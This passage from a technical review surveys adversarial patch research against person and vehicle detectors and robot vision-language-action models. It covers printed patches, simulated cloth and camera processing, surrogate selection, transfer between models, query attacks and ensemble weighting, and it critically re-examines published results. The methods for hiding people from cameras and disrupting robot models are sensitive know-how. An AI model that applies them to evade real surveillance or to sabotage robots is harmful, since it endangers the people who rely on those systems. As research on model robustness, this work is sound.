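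The same team's printed test was too small to show whether measured colours help in practice. They photographed decals on model vehicles, at distances that imitated the simulated altitudes, and none of the 21 attempts fooled the detector. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere up to 13.3%, which includes the simulated rate of 12.1%.

Another approach is to predict how each colour will look after it is printed and photographed. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, reports that a patch optimised only on digital images generally loses its effect once printed. It photographs a printed colour board and trains a small network to convert the original colours into the photographed ones. The optimiser then uses the converted colours. The conversion accounts for the printer, camera and lighting together, but it may become inaccurate if any of them changes.

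As *AdvScene* (2026) notes, EOT, TV and NPS improve how researchers make patches but leave open how to evaluate them.

### Patches built from clusters

Bagley and colleagues address changes of scale by directly limiting the detail in the patch. At every step, their method groups nearby pixels of similar colour into clusters, called superpixels, gives each cluster its average colour, and passes the resulting patch to the surrogate.

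To give the optimiser a gradient through this grouping, Bagley and colleagues assume that a tiny change in colour does not move a pixel to another cluster. In a cluster of 25 pixels, raising one pixel by 0.25 raises the average by 0.01, so every pixel receives the average of the cluster's gradients. The software regroups the pixels at each step, so the cluster boundaries can move as the pattern develops.

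The researchers made their patches on YOLOv2 and tested them on that detector and seven held-out ones. The table gives average precision (mAP for a single class) on five of the eight detectors. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Detector | Random noise | Thys and colleagues | First cluster patch | Second cluster patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (surrogate) | 92.2% | 25.0% | 22.2% | 16.3% |
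| YOLOv5s | 93.8% | 33.3% | 37.7% | 44.2% |
| YOLOv5m | 96.7% | 74.1% | 62.4% | 66.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5% | 72.6% | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| DETR | 77.7% | 51.2% | 48.9% | 50.6% |

The cluster patches beat the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues on every detector except YOLOv5s. The average improvement across all seven held-out detectors was about four points for the first patch and one point for the second. Clustering a finished patch did not help and left YOLOv2 with 30.6%, so the clusters have to be part of the optimisation.

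Differences of a few points may be due to chance. Bagley and colleagues selected the two patches after trying a wide range of settings, and they used a fixed random seed. A patch they made with the 2019 method but without NPS left YOLOv2 with 44.6% instead of 25.0%. NPS only concerns printing, so it should not make a patch that much stronger on digital images. The gap suggests that two runs of nearly the same method can differ by more than the cluster patches differ from the original.

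For the physical tests, the team showed the patches on a screen in front of cardboard figures, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The cluster patches tended to lower YOLOv2's objectness more than the 2019 patch did at most distances, although the results were noisy. All the patches generally weakened with distance. A screen can reproduce colours that a printer cannot, so these tests provide little evidence about printed patches. The team also ran physical tests on held-out detectors, but the transfer results were "not good enough to be reported".

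It is also unclear whether resistance to scaling explains the improvement. The chosen patches had several thousand clusters, or more than 50 along each side if the clusters are equal in size. In the earlier example, the patch is only 20 pixels wide in the model's input at 5 metres, so each pixel would still mix at least six clusters. However, neighbouring clusters of similar colour may form larger shapes that survive scaling. Checking whether the advantage over an ordinary patch grows with distance would be a more direct test.

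### Modelling cloth, position and light

*AdvReal* uses two kinds of image in each optimisation step. For the first, the software pastes the patch onto photographs of people, randomly varying its size, rotation and position. For the second, it renders a 3D figure in a shirt and trousers covered with the patch and places the figure in a street scene.

To create folds, the software finds the points of the cloth under most stress, moves them at random and makes the surrounding fabric follow smoothly. A limit on each movement prevents impossible shapes. The software then chooses a plausible position in the street photograph and renders the figure there. It also renders a nearer and a farther version, halving the figure's width when the distance doubles, and adjusts the figure's brightness and contrast to match the scene. The loss adds the detection scores from both kinds of image to a total variation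 (TV) penalty.

The developers made a patch on YOLOv2 and tested it on rendered people with eight detectors. It succeeded 89.4% of the time on YOLOv2 and averaged 66.8% on the seven held-out detectors, ranging from 51.1% for Faster R-CNN to 77.9% for YOLOv3. The best competing method averaged 40.1%. White, grey and noise patches averaged between 2% and 4%, so covering the clothes explains very little of the effect.

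The comparison favours AdvReal because the test images came from the same kind of simulation that its developers used to make the patch. The other patches were made without these simulated folds and lighting. AdvReal's lead over T-SEA on YOLOv12 also comes from this digital test, although the paper's abstract describes it as a physical result.

In the physical trials, people wore printed clothes with six copies of the patch on the top and eight on the trousers. The developers photographed them at 2, 3 and 4 metres and ran YOLOv5 on the images, with these success rates:

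| Patch | Good light: 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | Poor light: 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvReal, made on YOLOv2 | 81% | 93% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 34% |
| T-SEA | 84% | 94% | 81% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Thys and colleagues | 81% | 35% | 27% | 35% | 13% | 11% |

AdvReal's patch clearly outperformed the 2019 patch beyond 2 metres, but its large lead over T-SEA in the digital test disappeared in these trials. T-SEA did about as well in most conditions and far better at 4 metres in poor light, where the AdvReal patch's success rate fell to 34%. That drop may be peculiar to one patch, because AdvReal patches made on four other detectors succeeded at least 90% of the time in the same condition. The results support making a patch under varied conditions, but they do not show that modelling cloth and position in 3D works better than T-SEA's simpler approach. The trials also stop at 4 metres,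 before distance removes much detail.

### The camera's own processing

Different cameras can produce noticeably different images of the same scene. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) used these differences to make attacks that work through one type of camera but not another, even when both feed the same classifier.

EOT can include the camera only if gradients can be calculated through its image processing, and conventional ISPs do not allow this. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, trained a neural network to imitate an ISP, with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise removal. The optimisation alternates between changing the patch to hide the person better and, with the patch fixed, searching for the ISP settings that make the person easiest to detect. The patch is therefore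 optimised against difficult settings as well as typical ones.

They photographed the same scenes with two cameras and four phones, taking 20 images per device for each patch. They had full access to the detector, a version of YOLOv5, but had not modelled any of the six devices.

| Patch | Lowest success on any device | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Thys and colleagues | 0% | 35% | 18% |
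| Wei and colleagues, no simulated camera | 55% | 85% | 70% |
| Simulated camera, no search for difficult settings | 50% | 80% | 68% |
| Full method | 90% | 100% | 96% |

The device clearly matters for the 2019 patch, which never worked on one phone and worked a third of the time on one camera. The simulated camera explains only part of the new method's lead, since the version without it already averaged 70%. Adding the simulated camera improved results only when the optimisation also searched for difficult settings. With 20 images per device, small differences between devices may be due to chance, but the gap between 68% and 96% is probably too large for that.

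In Wei and colleagues' digital tests, their patch succeeded 54.4% of the time on the original images and between 57.4% and 73.8% under four altered ISP settings. These results do not support, as a general rule, their argument that camera processing naturally weakens attacks. Success with random noise also rose, from 7.3% to as much as 14.9%, so part of the increase may come from the detector working less well on altered pictures.

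T-SEA's results depend heavily on the set-up. Against a YOLOv5 detector, it succeeded on at most 5% of the images from any device in Wei and colleagues' trials, but on 81% to 98% in the trials of *AdvReal*. Wei and colleagues used a single patch a fifth as tall as the person, while people in the *AdvReal* trials wore 14 copies of the patch.

### Whether more simulated variation helps

A patch that works from only one angle in one light is of little use outside a laboratory, so the optimisation has to include some variation in viewpoint and lighting. But the same fixed pattern has to work in every condition, and a change that helps in one may hurt in another. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. A patch of fixed size has little room for a larger change. If a transformation replaced every pixel with a random value,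 no pattern could work.

Shrestha and colleagues measured how much strength a patch loses when it has to work for all vehicles and views. They compared such patches with ones made separately for each of 24 simulated aerial images. They also counted the vehicle pixels outside the patch that the model stopped recognising.

| Patch | Success | Vehicle pixels lost outside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| One image, any colours | 100% | 47.0% |
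| One image, printable | 100% | 26.2% |
| All images, any colours | 58.3% | 6.5% |
| All images, printable | 41.7% | 3.0% |

The single-image patches set an upper limit on performance, because the team tested each on the image it was made for, without simulated printing. Still, a single pattern could not work equally well for all the views. A general patch performed almost as poorly on its training images as on new ones, so the problem was not a failure to generalise.

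More variation also makes the gradient noisier, because each step samples only a few of the possible conditions. Halving the noise takes about four times as many samples. The optimisation can also fail, which can make a model look more robust than it is. Against one segmentation model, a patch by Shrestha and colleagues succeeded only 0.5% of the time, no better than an ordinary decal. After they changed the loss and how the software adjusted the colours, the success rate rose to 5.9%.

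Combining several kinds of variation can bring smaller gains than expected. In a digital test of *AdvReal*, the basic method had a success rate of 87.5%. Adding a cloth model raised this to 91.6%, and randomly changing the surrogate's layers raised it to 89.2%, but the two together gave 87.0%. Adding realistic placement and lighting to both gave 93.7%. The percentages correspond to 462 trials, so the full method succeeded in 29 more trials than the basic one, while the cloth model and layer changes together succeeded in two fewer. Without repeated optimisations, it is hard to tell whether those two additions interfered with each other.

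The most useful variation is therefore the kind the target camera will encounter. A camera fixed above an entrance has a narrow range of distances, angles and lighting, and a patch made for that range could be considerably stronger than one made to work anywhere. Testing such a camera only with general-purpose patches may underestimate how vulnerable it is.

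## Which surrogate model produces patches that transfer

A patch that survives printing and a change of viewpoint may still fail on a model other than its surrogate. Whether it transfers depends largely on what the two models have in common, which is hard to judge from their names or designs. Comparisons of surrogates provide some rules of thumb, but no surrogate has proved best against every target.

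### An illustration with four pixels

A patch can be ideal for the surrogate and useless against the target. Suppose a patch has four pixels, each with a value between −1 and 1, and each model multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Surrogate A has weights (3, −2, 1, −1), and target B has weights (2, −1, −2, 1).

To lower A's score as far as possible, each pixel has to take the extreme value with the opposite sign to its weight. The best patch for A is therefore (−1, 1, −1, 1). Compared with a patch of zeros, it changes the two scores as follows:

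- A: 3(−1) − 2(1) + 1(−1) − 1(1) = −7
- B: 2(−1) − 1(1) − 2(−1) + 1(1) = 0

Both models could still be accurate on ordinary images. If real objects mostly produce the pattern (1, −1, 0, 0), A scores them 5 and B scores them 3. The models react in opposite ways only to the last two pixels, which rarely matter in real photographs but make up half the patch.

A patch that is weaker on the surrogate can transfer better. The patch (−1, 1, 0, 0) lowers A's score by only 5, but it lowers B's by 3. Transfer can also work in only one direction. B's best patch, (−1, 1, 1, −1), lowers B's score by 6 and A's by 3, but A's best patch has no effect on B.

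Real detectors are not linear. The gradient takes the place of the weights, and it changes as the patch develops.

### Why models have weaknesses in common

Most explanations of transfer come from research on faint changes to whole images. The simplest is that two models trained on the same pictures learn the same patterns. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* cites a test of this idea by Staff and colleagues, who attacked detectors trained on different sets of images. Their results suggest that attacks transfer better when the training sets overlap more.

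In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed a related explanation based on the patterns that models learn. Training rewards any pattern that helps predict the right label, including fragile ones that people do not notice and a small change can destroy. If two models rely on the same fragile pattern, the same change fools both.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism inside the network that makes it vulnerable to attack, and tests it directly. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions it uses for different concepts overlap. Changing the evidence for one concept therefore shifts the scores of others, and an attack can exploit these side effects. If two networks arrange their concepts the same way, the same attack should work on both.

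To test this, the researchers trained small networks on artificial data and varied only how the inputs occurred together. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting points arranged their concepts differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When a pattern linked all the inputs, the networks arranged their concepts almost identically, and 98% transferred. In a network with enough dimensions to keep all the classes separate, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

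The networks in each condition had the same design and the same kind of training data, yet there was almost no transfer in the first condition. Shared data and architecture are therefore not enough for transfer unless they also lead the networks to the same internal arrangement. The evidence for real photographs is less direct. Image classifiers with different random starting points developed similar overlaps between classes.

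These explanations may apply only partly to patches. A faint change has to exploit fragile patterns because it cannot alter much else, but a patch can include shapes that people recognise, such as the teddy bear that Thys and colleagues obtained. Different models probably respond more similarly to such shapes than to fragile patterns.

The third explanation is a shared image encoder, or backbone, which is the part of a network that turns pixels into features for the later layers. Developers often start from a public encoder instead of training their own. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that attacks transferred between Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which both used the ResNet-50 encoder. Attacks did not transfer in either direction between the same Faster R-CNN and Mask2Former, which used a transformer encoder called Swin. These two models also differed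 in the rest of their design, so the encoder may not be the only reason. Even between the two ResNet-50 models, the same attack produced different numbers and sizes of false objects.

### A comparison of 28 detectors

In August 2024, researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB published *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, an early systematic comparison of surrogate models for patches. They optimised ten patches on each of 28 detectors, using photographs from the INRIA Person training set, and measured how much each group of ten lowered the mAP of every detector. They tested the patches on the INRIA test set and on COCO photographs of people.

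Patches trained on larger detectors usually transferred better than those trained on smaller detectors from the same family. Patches from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models transferred best, while those from YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred poorly. The results were similar on both sets of photographs, so the patches did not depend on the scenes used to make them. The paper's heatmaps show the ranking more clearly than the size of the differences.

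Failed optimisation probably explains the poor patches from YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR. That explanation is less convincing for the two small YOLOv8 models, because the team got better results with the same loss on the larger ones. Size, or something that goes with it, seems to matter for the YOLOv8 models.

The team also used an image classifier to compare the patches' appearance. Patches made on the same detector family tended to resemble each other. The patches made on RT-DETR and the second-smallest YOLOv8 model were the least typical and among the weakest. This fits the idea that good patches contain patterns that many detectors respond to, although a failed optimisation could also produce an unusual patch.

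It is unclear why larger detectors should make better surrogates, and research on image classifiers suggests the opposite. *RobustBlack* (2024), which tested attacks on hardened classifiers, describes a known pattern in which attacks made on simpler or shallower models tend to transfer better to complex ones. The advantage of larger models may therefore be specific to detectors, to patches or to the 28 models in the study.

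All of those models except RT-DETR were YOLO detectors, and all used weights trained on COCO. The study therefore compares surrogates under conditions that favour transfer. It does not show how well the patches would work against a different type of detector, or one trained on a company's private images.

### Newer detectors

Later work confirms that some recent detectors are hard targets. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which builds camouflage from coloured cells, found YOLOv9e the most robust of the YOLO models it tested, with a mean drop in average precision of 0.18. The much smaller YOLOv12n came second, with a drop of 0.27. The paper links such surprising results to differences in the models' baseline scores, as the smallest models scored about 20 points lower than the largest even with unoptimised reference patterns.

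In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed patterned clothing to hide people from cameras mounted high above a street. They used YOLOv2 as the surrogate and compared their pattern with earlier ones on three newer detectors. The table gives the detectors' recall with each pattern, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Patch made on YOLOv2 | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|
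| T-SEA | 95.4% | 97.6% | 94.7% |
| AdvReal | 82.9% | 85.9% | 92.6% |
| AdvSerial | 63.8% | 67.1% | 92.4% |

None of the three had much effect on YOLOv12n, although it shares the YOLO name with the surrogate. In a digital test by AdvReal's developers, its patch worked much better against a YOLOv12 detector. The two tests differed in viewpoint and in how the patch was applied, so a transfer rate measured in one set-up can be badly wrong for another. Huang and colleagues chose YOLOv2 because it was the only surrogate that all the earlier methods supported. This made the comparison fair, but researchers who keep using an old surrogate for this reason may underestimate what a newer one could do.

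Huang and colleagues also made patches on several detectors and tested each on the others:

- A patch made on YOLOv5 succeeded 87.05% of the time on YOLOv2.
- Patches made on YOLO detectors succeeded between 16.19% and 61.90% of the time on Deformable DETR, which uses a transformer.
- A patch made on Deformable DETR succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO detectors.

The difference between the last two results resembles the one-way transfer in the four-pixel example. It could mean that Deformable DETR is a better surrogate than the YOLO detectors, or that it is a harder target. A fair comparison of surrogates has to use the same target. Against YOLOv2, the closely related YOLOv5 was a better surrogate than Deformable DETR, but patches made on Deformable DETR worked almost equally well against the different YOLO models.

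The evidence on transfer between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN is contradictory. Huang and colleagues report that patches made on YOLO detectors succeeded against Faster R-CNN between 3.81% and 29.90% of the time, but in a separate comparison in the same paper they report 79.24% for their YOLOv2 patch. Yan and colleagues describe strong transfer in both directions, but conflicting labels in their results make this hard to confirm.

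Attacks can transfer poorly even between networks of the same broad type. In one *SwitchPatch* test, attacks made on YOLOv3 succeeded 50.0% of the time on YOLOv5 but only 26.1% on EfficientDet, though all three are convolutional networks. Attacks made on YOLOv5 succeeded 46.9% of the time on YOLOv3 and 30.9% on EfficientDet.

### Transformers and attention

A transformer divides an image into small regions and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. In a step called attention, it updates each token with information from the others, giving more weight to those with higher attention scores. Attention lets a patch influence the tokens of regions it does not cover.

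Patches designed for convolutional detectors can also affect transformers. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested such patches on transformer classifiers and measured attack success rates from 40.04% to 99.97%. These cannot be treated as transfer rates, because some of the classification errors may have come from the patch covering part of the image, and the paper leaves a comparison with random noise to future work.

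*Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LQA, a method that attacks attention directly and uses the detector DETR as its surrogate. In DETR, image tokens first exchange information in an encoder. A decoder then uses a fixed set of "object queries", each of which gathers information from the image and may detect one object.

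LQA adds two terms to the usual loss and smoothness penalty. The first raises the attention scores between the patch and other tokens inside the same object's box. Earlier methods tried to draw attention from the whole image, but background and objects have very different features, so one patch can't easily influence both. The second term reduces the share of each decoder result that comes from the object query itself, so the image, and therefore the patch, has more influence.

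The researchers tested the patches on five held-out DETR-based detectors. The table shows by how many points each patch lowered mAP on the INRIA photographs. GNS, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, adjusts gradients to improve transfer.

| Held-out detector | Image encoder | Basic patch | GNS | LQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-DETR | ResNet-50 | 32.7 | 34.4 | 64.4 |
| DAB-DETR | ResNet-50 | 26.4 | 37.5 | 60.4 |
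| Conditional DETR | ResNet-50 | 38.3 | 57.3 | 68.5 |
| Deformable DETR | ResNet-50 | 36.5 | 45.2 | 56.6 |
| DINO | Swin | 16.7 | 22.1 | 38.5 |

LQA's average drop was 57.7 points, compared with 39.3 for GNS. Most of the improvement over the basic patch came from the first term, which on its own raised the drop from 30.1 points to 52.0. The decoder term alone raised it only to 34.4.

All six methods in the INRIA comparison affected DINO the least. It is also the only detector there that does not use ResNet-50, the usual encoder for DETR. This is consistent with the idea that a shared encoder helps transfer, although DINO also differs from DETR in its training and in how it selects object queries.

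On the COCO photographs, LQA again beat the other methods on every detector. The paper gives LQA's average drop as 33.82 points, but the five individual results average 39.22. If the individual results are correct, LQA's lead over GNS was about ten points instead of the five the paper reports. The comparison has no control patch. It also includes only relatives of DETR, so it doesn't show whether disrupting attention in DETR also produces a good patch against YOLO.

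### Robot models with a common ancestor

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are useful for studying shared encoders more closely. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually build VLAs by adapting a public model, so the original model is often known and anyone can download it.

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made patches on OpenVLA, a public seven-billion-parameter VLA whose image encoder combines two other public encoders. They tested the patches in a simulator on two groups of held-out models. The first group was OpenVLA-OFT models, which other researchers had made by training OpenVLA further. One of these was trained on all four sets of test tasks, and four others were trained on one set each. The second group contained only π0, which differs from OpenVLA in its architecture, training data and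 method of producing movements.

The table gives the share of tasks each target completed, based on 400 attempts per figure. The last two columns are for patches made on two versions of OpenVLA, one trained in the same simulator and the other on recordings of real robots.

| Target | No patch | Surrogate trained in simulator | Surrogate trained on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, all tasks | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
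| OpenVLA-OFT, separate models | 97.00% | 43.50% | 61.50% |
| π0 | 92.00% | 86.00% | 83.50% |

The patches almost disabled one descendant of OpenVLA but lowered π0's success rate by only six points. In a separate test, a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate by almost as much, from 76.5% to 71.7%. Much of the drop on π0 may therefore have nothing to do with the optimised pattern.

The surrogate trained in the simulator produced much stronger patches against OpenVLA's descendants than the one trained on real robots, although the two had the same architecture. This supports the shared-data explanation. But the researchers also optimised each patch on images from its surrogate's training environment, so part of the difference may be due to how closely those images matched the test scenes.

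Lu and colleagues tested whether the models' internal features were similar. A single linear conversion from the surrogate's features to the target's accounted for about 65% of the variation. They then derived a lower limit on how far a patch must move the target's features:

change in target ≥ σ × change in surrogate − ε

Here σ is the smallest factor by which the conversion stretches or shrinks any change, and ε is the largest possible error from what the conversion does not capture. For illustration, if the change in the surrogate is 10, σ is 0.5 and ε is 2, the target's features must change by at least 3. If σ is only 0.1, the lower limit is −1, so the target's features might not change at all. A change in the features may also be harmless to the task. The formula therefore explains how transfer can arise, but it cannot be used to predict how often a robot will fail.

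The choice of loss also affects transfer. Older attacks tried to change the robot's final movements. Lu and colleagues found that some of the resulting patches looked like the robot's gripper, and *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) likewise found that such a patch produces strong robot-like features at its location in the image. Lu and colleagues instead push the encoder's features away from their normal values. Removing this part of the loss weakened the attack, and the separate OpenVLA-OFT models completed 85.75% of tasks instead of 61.50%. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) and *VLA-Hijack* (2026) also target the model's perception, the latter by suppressing its perception of the real robot arm.

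*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses an even more distant surrogate. Its attack needs no VLA, only the public vision-language model that the target's developers started from. The patches most affect tasks that require the robot to locate a named object precisely. They have almost no effect when adaptation has rewritten the features inherited from that model, or when the part of the target that produces movements smooths out disturbances.

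The shared-encoder explanation predicts this pattern. The pattern also means developers cannot assume that further training removes a public model's weaknesses. If the inherited features remain largely intact, the public model is still a close surrogate, even when the developer keeps the new weights secret.

### Surrogates hardened against attacks

Adversarial training hardens a model by including attacked images in its training data. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that hardened image classifiers can make better surrogates. It argues that attacks on ordinary classifiers exploit details specific to one model, whereas attacks on hardened classifiers have to disrupt broader visual features that many models use.

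*RobustBlack*, by contrast, found that hardened surrogates did worse against ordinary classifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that simple attacks transferred well between hardened classifiers but poorly in every other pairing. The hardened classifiers were sensitive to the same regions of the image, even when their architectures differed.

The degree of hardening may explain part of the disagreement. *RobustBlack* studied extremely robust models, while earlier work used only mildly robust ones. Mild hardening may remove a surrogate's peculiarities, but stronger hardening may change its features so much that it no longer resembles an ordinary target. All three papers studied classifiers, and none settles the question for printed patches.

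Evidence from patches is mixed on whether hardening the surrogate improves transfer. Bayer and colleagues repeatedly hardened a detector against patches, made new patches on each resulting version, and tested them on 21 ordinary detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. Under one of their training schemes, patches from later rounds were generally less effective, although those from the second round were more effective than those from the first. Bayer and colleagues suggest the general decline is because less hardened detectors have internal activations closer to those of the ordinary targets.

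Lu and colleagues thought adversarial training would take too much compute for a large VLA, so they imitated it by adding small changes to each image that counteracted the patch during optimisation. The targets completed 61.50% of tasks with this step and 62.25% without it, a difference of three attempts in 400. Lu and colleagues count this as evidence that the step helps, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

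### Similarity, breadth, size and resolution

When a tester knows the likely target, a closely related model is usually the best surrogate to start with. The results for YOLOv5 and for OpenVLA's descendants both support this. However, a shared encoder or common ancestor is better evidence of similarity than a shared family name, as the weak results of YOLOv2 patches on YOLOv12n show.

When the target is unknown, a surrogate whose patches transfer moderately well to many models is safer than one whose patches transfer very well to related models. *Defense That Attacks* makes this argument for classifiers, since an attacker who does not know the target's architecture cannot count on choosing a related surrogate. Deformable DETR looks promising as such a surrogate, but the evidence comes mainly from one paper with unexplained inconsistencies. An attacker can also combine several surrogates.

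Training data can matter as much as architecture. A public detector trained on COCO has learned mostly from everyday photographs, while the target may have been trained on overhead or infrared images. Further training the surrogate on suitable images, where available, should bring it closer to the target. But it might also tie the patch more closely to one kind of scene, as seems to have happened with the patches that resembled a robot's gripper.

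A larger surrogate takes more memory and computing time at every step of the optimisation. The patch maker optimises each patch only once, so the extra memory and time should rarely be decisive for an ordinary detector. They matter more for a model with billions of parameters, or when a study needs hundreds of patches to tell a real difference from chance.

Differences in input resolution can limit transfer even between similar models. If the target shrinks photographs more than the surrogate does, the patch loses fine detail, as it would at a greater distance. A lower-resolution surrogate avoids this problem but cannot make use of detail that would be preserved in a higher-resolution target. Large and small detectors often differ in both resolution and design, so it is hard to separate the two effects by comparing complete models.

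### Querying the target instead

An attacker who can submit images to the target and see its scores does not need a surrogate. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ColorFD* that a surrogate attack depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target, whereas a query attack avoids that dependence but typically needs many queries. Their method reduces the number of values to search over by using a few squares of plain colour. A patch of 100 × 100 freely chosen pixels has 30,000 colour values, while ten squares have only 50 values if each needs two for its position and three for its colour.

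*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) introduces PatchBandit, a query method that starts with a small patch and uses earlier results to choose a promising position. It then tries random variations of the pattern and moves towards those that lower the detector's confidence most. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

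An attack counted as successful if it lowered the confidence of the detector's top class by at least 0.25 and to 0.10 or less. The success rate was 77.5% on YOLOv5, 89.7% on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on the transformer-based YOLOS. The typical patch covered about 8% of the image on YOLOv5 and YOLOS but less than 1% on Faster R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN result is puzzling because the paper also reports a confidence drop of only 0.075 for that detector, below the 0.25 required for success.

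The paper gives two different medians for the number of queries on YOLOv5, 49 and 1,079. The smaller number probably counts rounds of optimisation. If each round takes 22 queries, with one more at the start of the run, 49 rounds take 49 × 22 + 1 = 1,079 queries. The same formula turns the paper's lower figure for Faster R-CNN, 8, into its higher one, 177. The figure for YOLOS is 290 in both places. If it also counts rounds, the true number of queries would be about 6,400.

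The paper uses the figure of 49 queries to argue that PatchBandit needs over a thousand times fewer than an earlier method, which needed about 110,000. With the corrected figure of 1,079, PatchBandit needs about a hundred times fewer. The two methods also do different jobs, since the earlier one made a single patch for many images and PatchBandit makes a new patch for each image.

The researchers tested one printed patch on bottles, using YOLOv5 and four combinations of bottle and viewpoint at distances of 40 to 54 centimetres. On the original bottle, the detector reported a chair from the front and a television monitor from 10 degrees off-centre. On two other bottles, it still reported a bottle, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but drew the box in the wrong place. Neither result would meet the paper's standard for success in digital images. The test had no control patch and used only one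 detector, so it provides no evidence of transfer between models.

A patch made through queries may also transfer less well to other models. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* cites a 2023 study of image classifiers by Alvarez and colleagues, in which attacks made without access to the model's internals did not transfer at all. If the same holds for patches, queries would suit testing one accessible system, but surrogates would be better for studying how widely a weakness is shared.

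## Optimising against several surrogates or varying one

A patch made on one surrogate can exploit details that no other model shares. To prevent this, researchers either optimise the patch on several surrogates (an ensemble) at once or randomly alter a single surrogate throughout the optimisation.

### The ensemble loss

With K surrogates, the usual loss is a weighted sum:

L(p) = w₁L₁(p) + w₂L₂(p) + … + w_K L_K(p)

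Here p is the patch, L₁ is the loss from the first surrogate's scores and w₁ is that surrogate's weight. The weights normally add up to 1. At each step, the software runs the images through every surrogate and combines the gradients using the same weights, so computing time grows with the number of surrogates.

One surrogate can dominate the optimisation even when all the losses have equal weights. A surrogate whose loss sums hundreds of box scores may contribute a much larger share of the combined gradient than one whose loss averages them. Some models are also easier to fool, so the optimiser can reduce the total loss mainly by lowering theirs. The resulting patch may differ little from one made on the dominant model alone.

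### A second surrogate in the four-pixel example

In the earlier four-pixel example, surrogate A had weights (3, −2, 1, −1) and target B had weights (2, −1, −2, 1). The best patch for A had no effect on B. Suppose the patch maker adds a second surrogate, C, with weights (1, 1, −3, 2). The weights of A and C add up to (4, −1, −2, 1), so the best patch for the sum is (−1, 1, 1, −1). The table shows how each patch changes the scores of A, C, B and another target, D, with weights (−1, −1, 2, 2).

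| Patch | A | C | B (held out) | D (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A alone: (−1, 1, −1, 1) | −7 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Best for A + C: (−1, 1, 1, −1) | −3 | −5 | −6 | 0 |
| Best worst case for A and C: (−1, 1, 1, −⅓) | −3.67 | −3.67 | −5.33 | +1.33 |

The weights of A and C have opposite signs on every pixel except the first. A's weight is larger in magnitude on the second pixel, so that pixel stays the same. C's weights are larger in magnitude on the last two, so adding C reverses both. The patch is now the best possible one for B, because the combined weights of A and C have the same signs as B's. It still has no effect on D. Adding a second surrogate can keep a patch from relying on a peculiarity of the first, but a patch that works on both may still fail on a third model.

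The example also shows how one model can dominate. If A's scores were on a scale ten times larger, the weights would add up to (31, −19, 7, −8). The best patch would again be the one for A alone, which raises C's score by 5.

### Giving more weight to the hardest model

Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, adjust the weights during the optimisation with a min-max rule:

minimise over p, maximise over w: Σ w_k L_k(p) − (γ/2) Σ (w_k − 1/K)²

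The software alternates between changing the patch to lower the weighted loss and changing the weights to raise it. The second step shifts weight towards the surrogate with the highest loss, which is the one the patch fools least. The term with γ pulls the weights back towards equality. If γ is zero, only the highest loss counts, and if γ is very large, the weights are effectively equal.

The last row of the table above is the min-max solution for A and C when γ is zero. Compared with equal weights, it improves the weaker of the two surrogate results from 3 to 3.67. But it has less effect on B and raises D's score, so a better balance between surrogates does not necessarily improve transfer.

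Tan and colleagues tested the rule on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, whose designs differ considerably. They compared it with five fixed pairs of weights, four of which are included in the table. The table gives average precision for detecting people.

| Weight on YOLOv3 / Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 87.00% | 91.04% | 80.68% |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 82.66% | 50.29% | 78.41% |
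| 0.85 / 0.15 | 82.06% | 54.83% | 78.01% |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 66.08% | 68.85% | 72.39% |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 40.25% | 76.45% | 69.88% |
| Min-max | 45.09% | 47.10% | 59.64% |

With equal weights, Faster R-CNN dominated and the patch barely affected YOLOv3. Faster R-CNN still dominated when YOLOv3 had 85% of the weight. The patch made with min-max weights worked on both detectors and also did better on YOLOv2. For the more similar pair of YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, equal weights worked well, and min-max weights lowered the held-out result on Faster R-CNN only from 62.44% to 60.91%.

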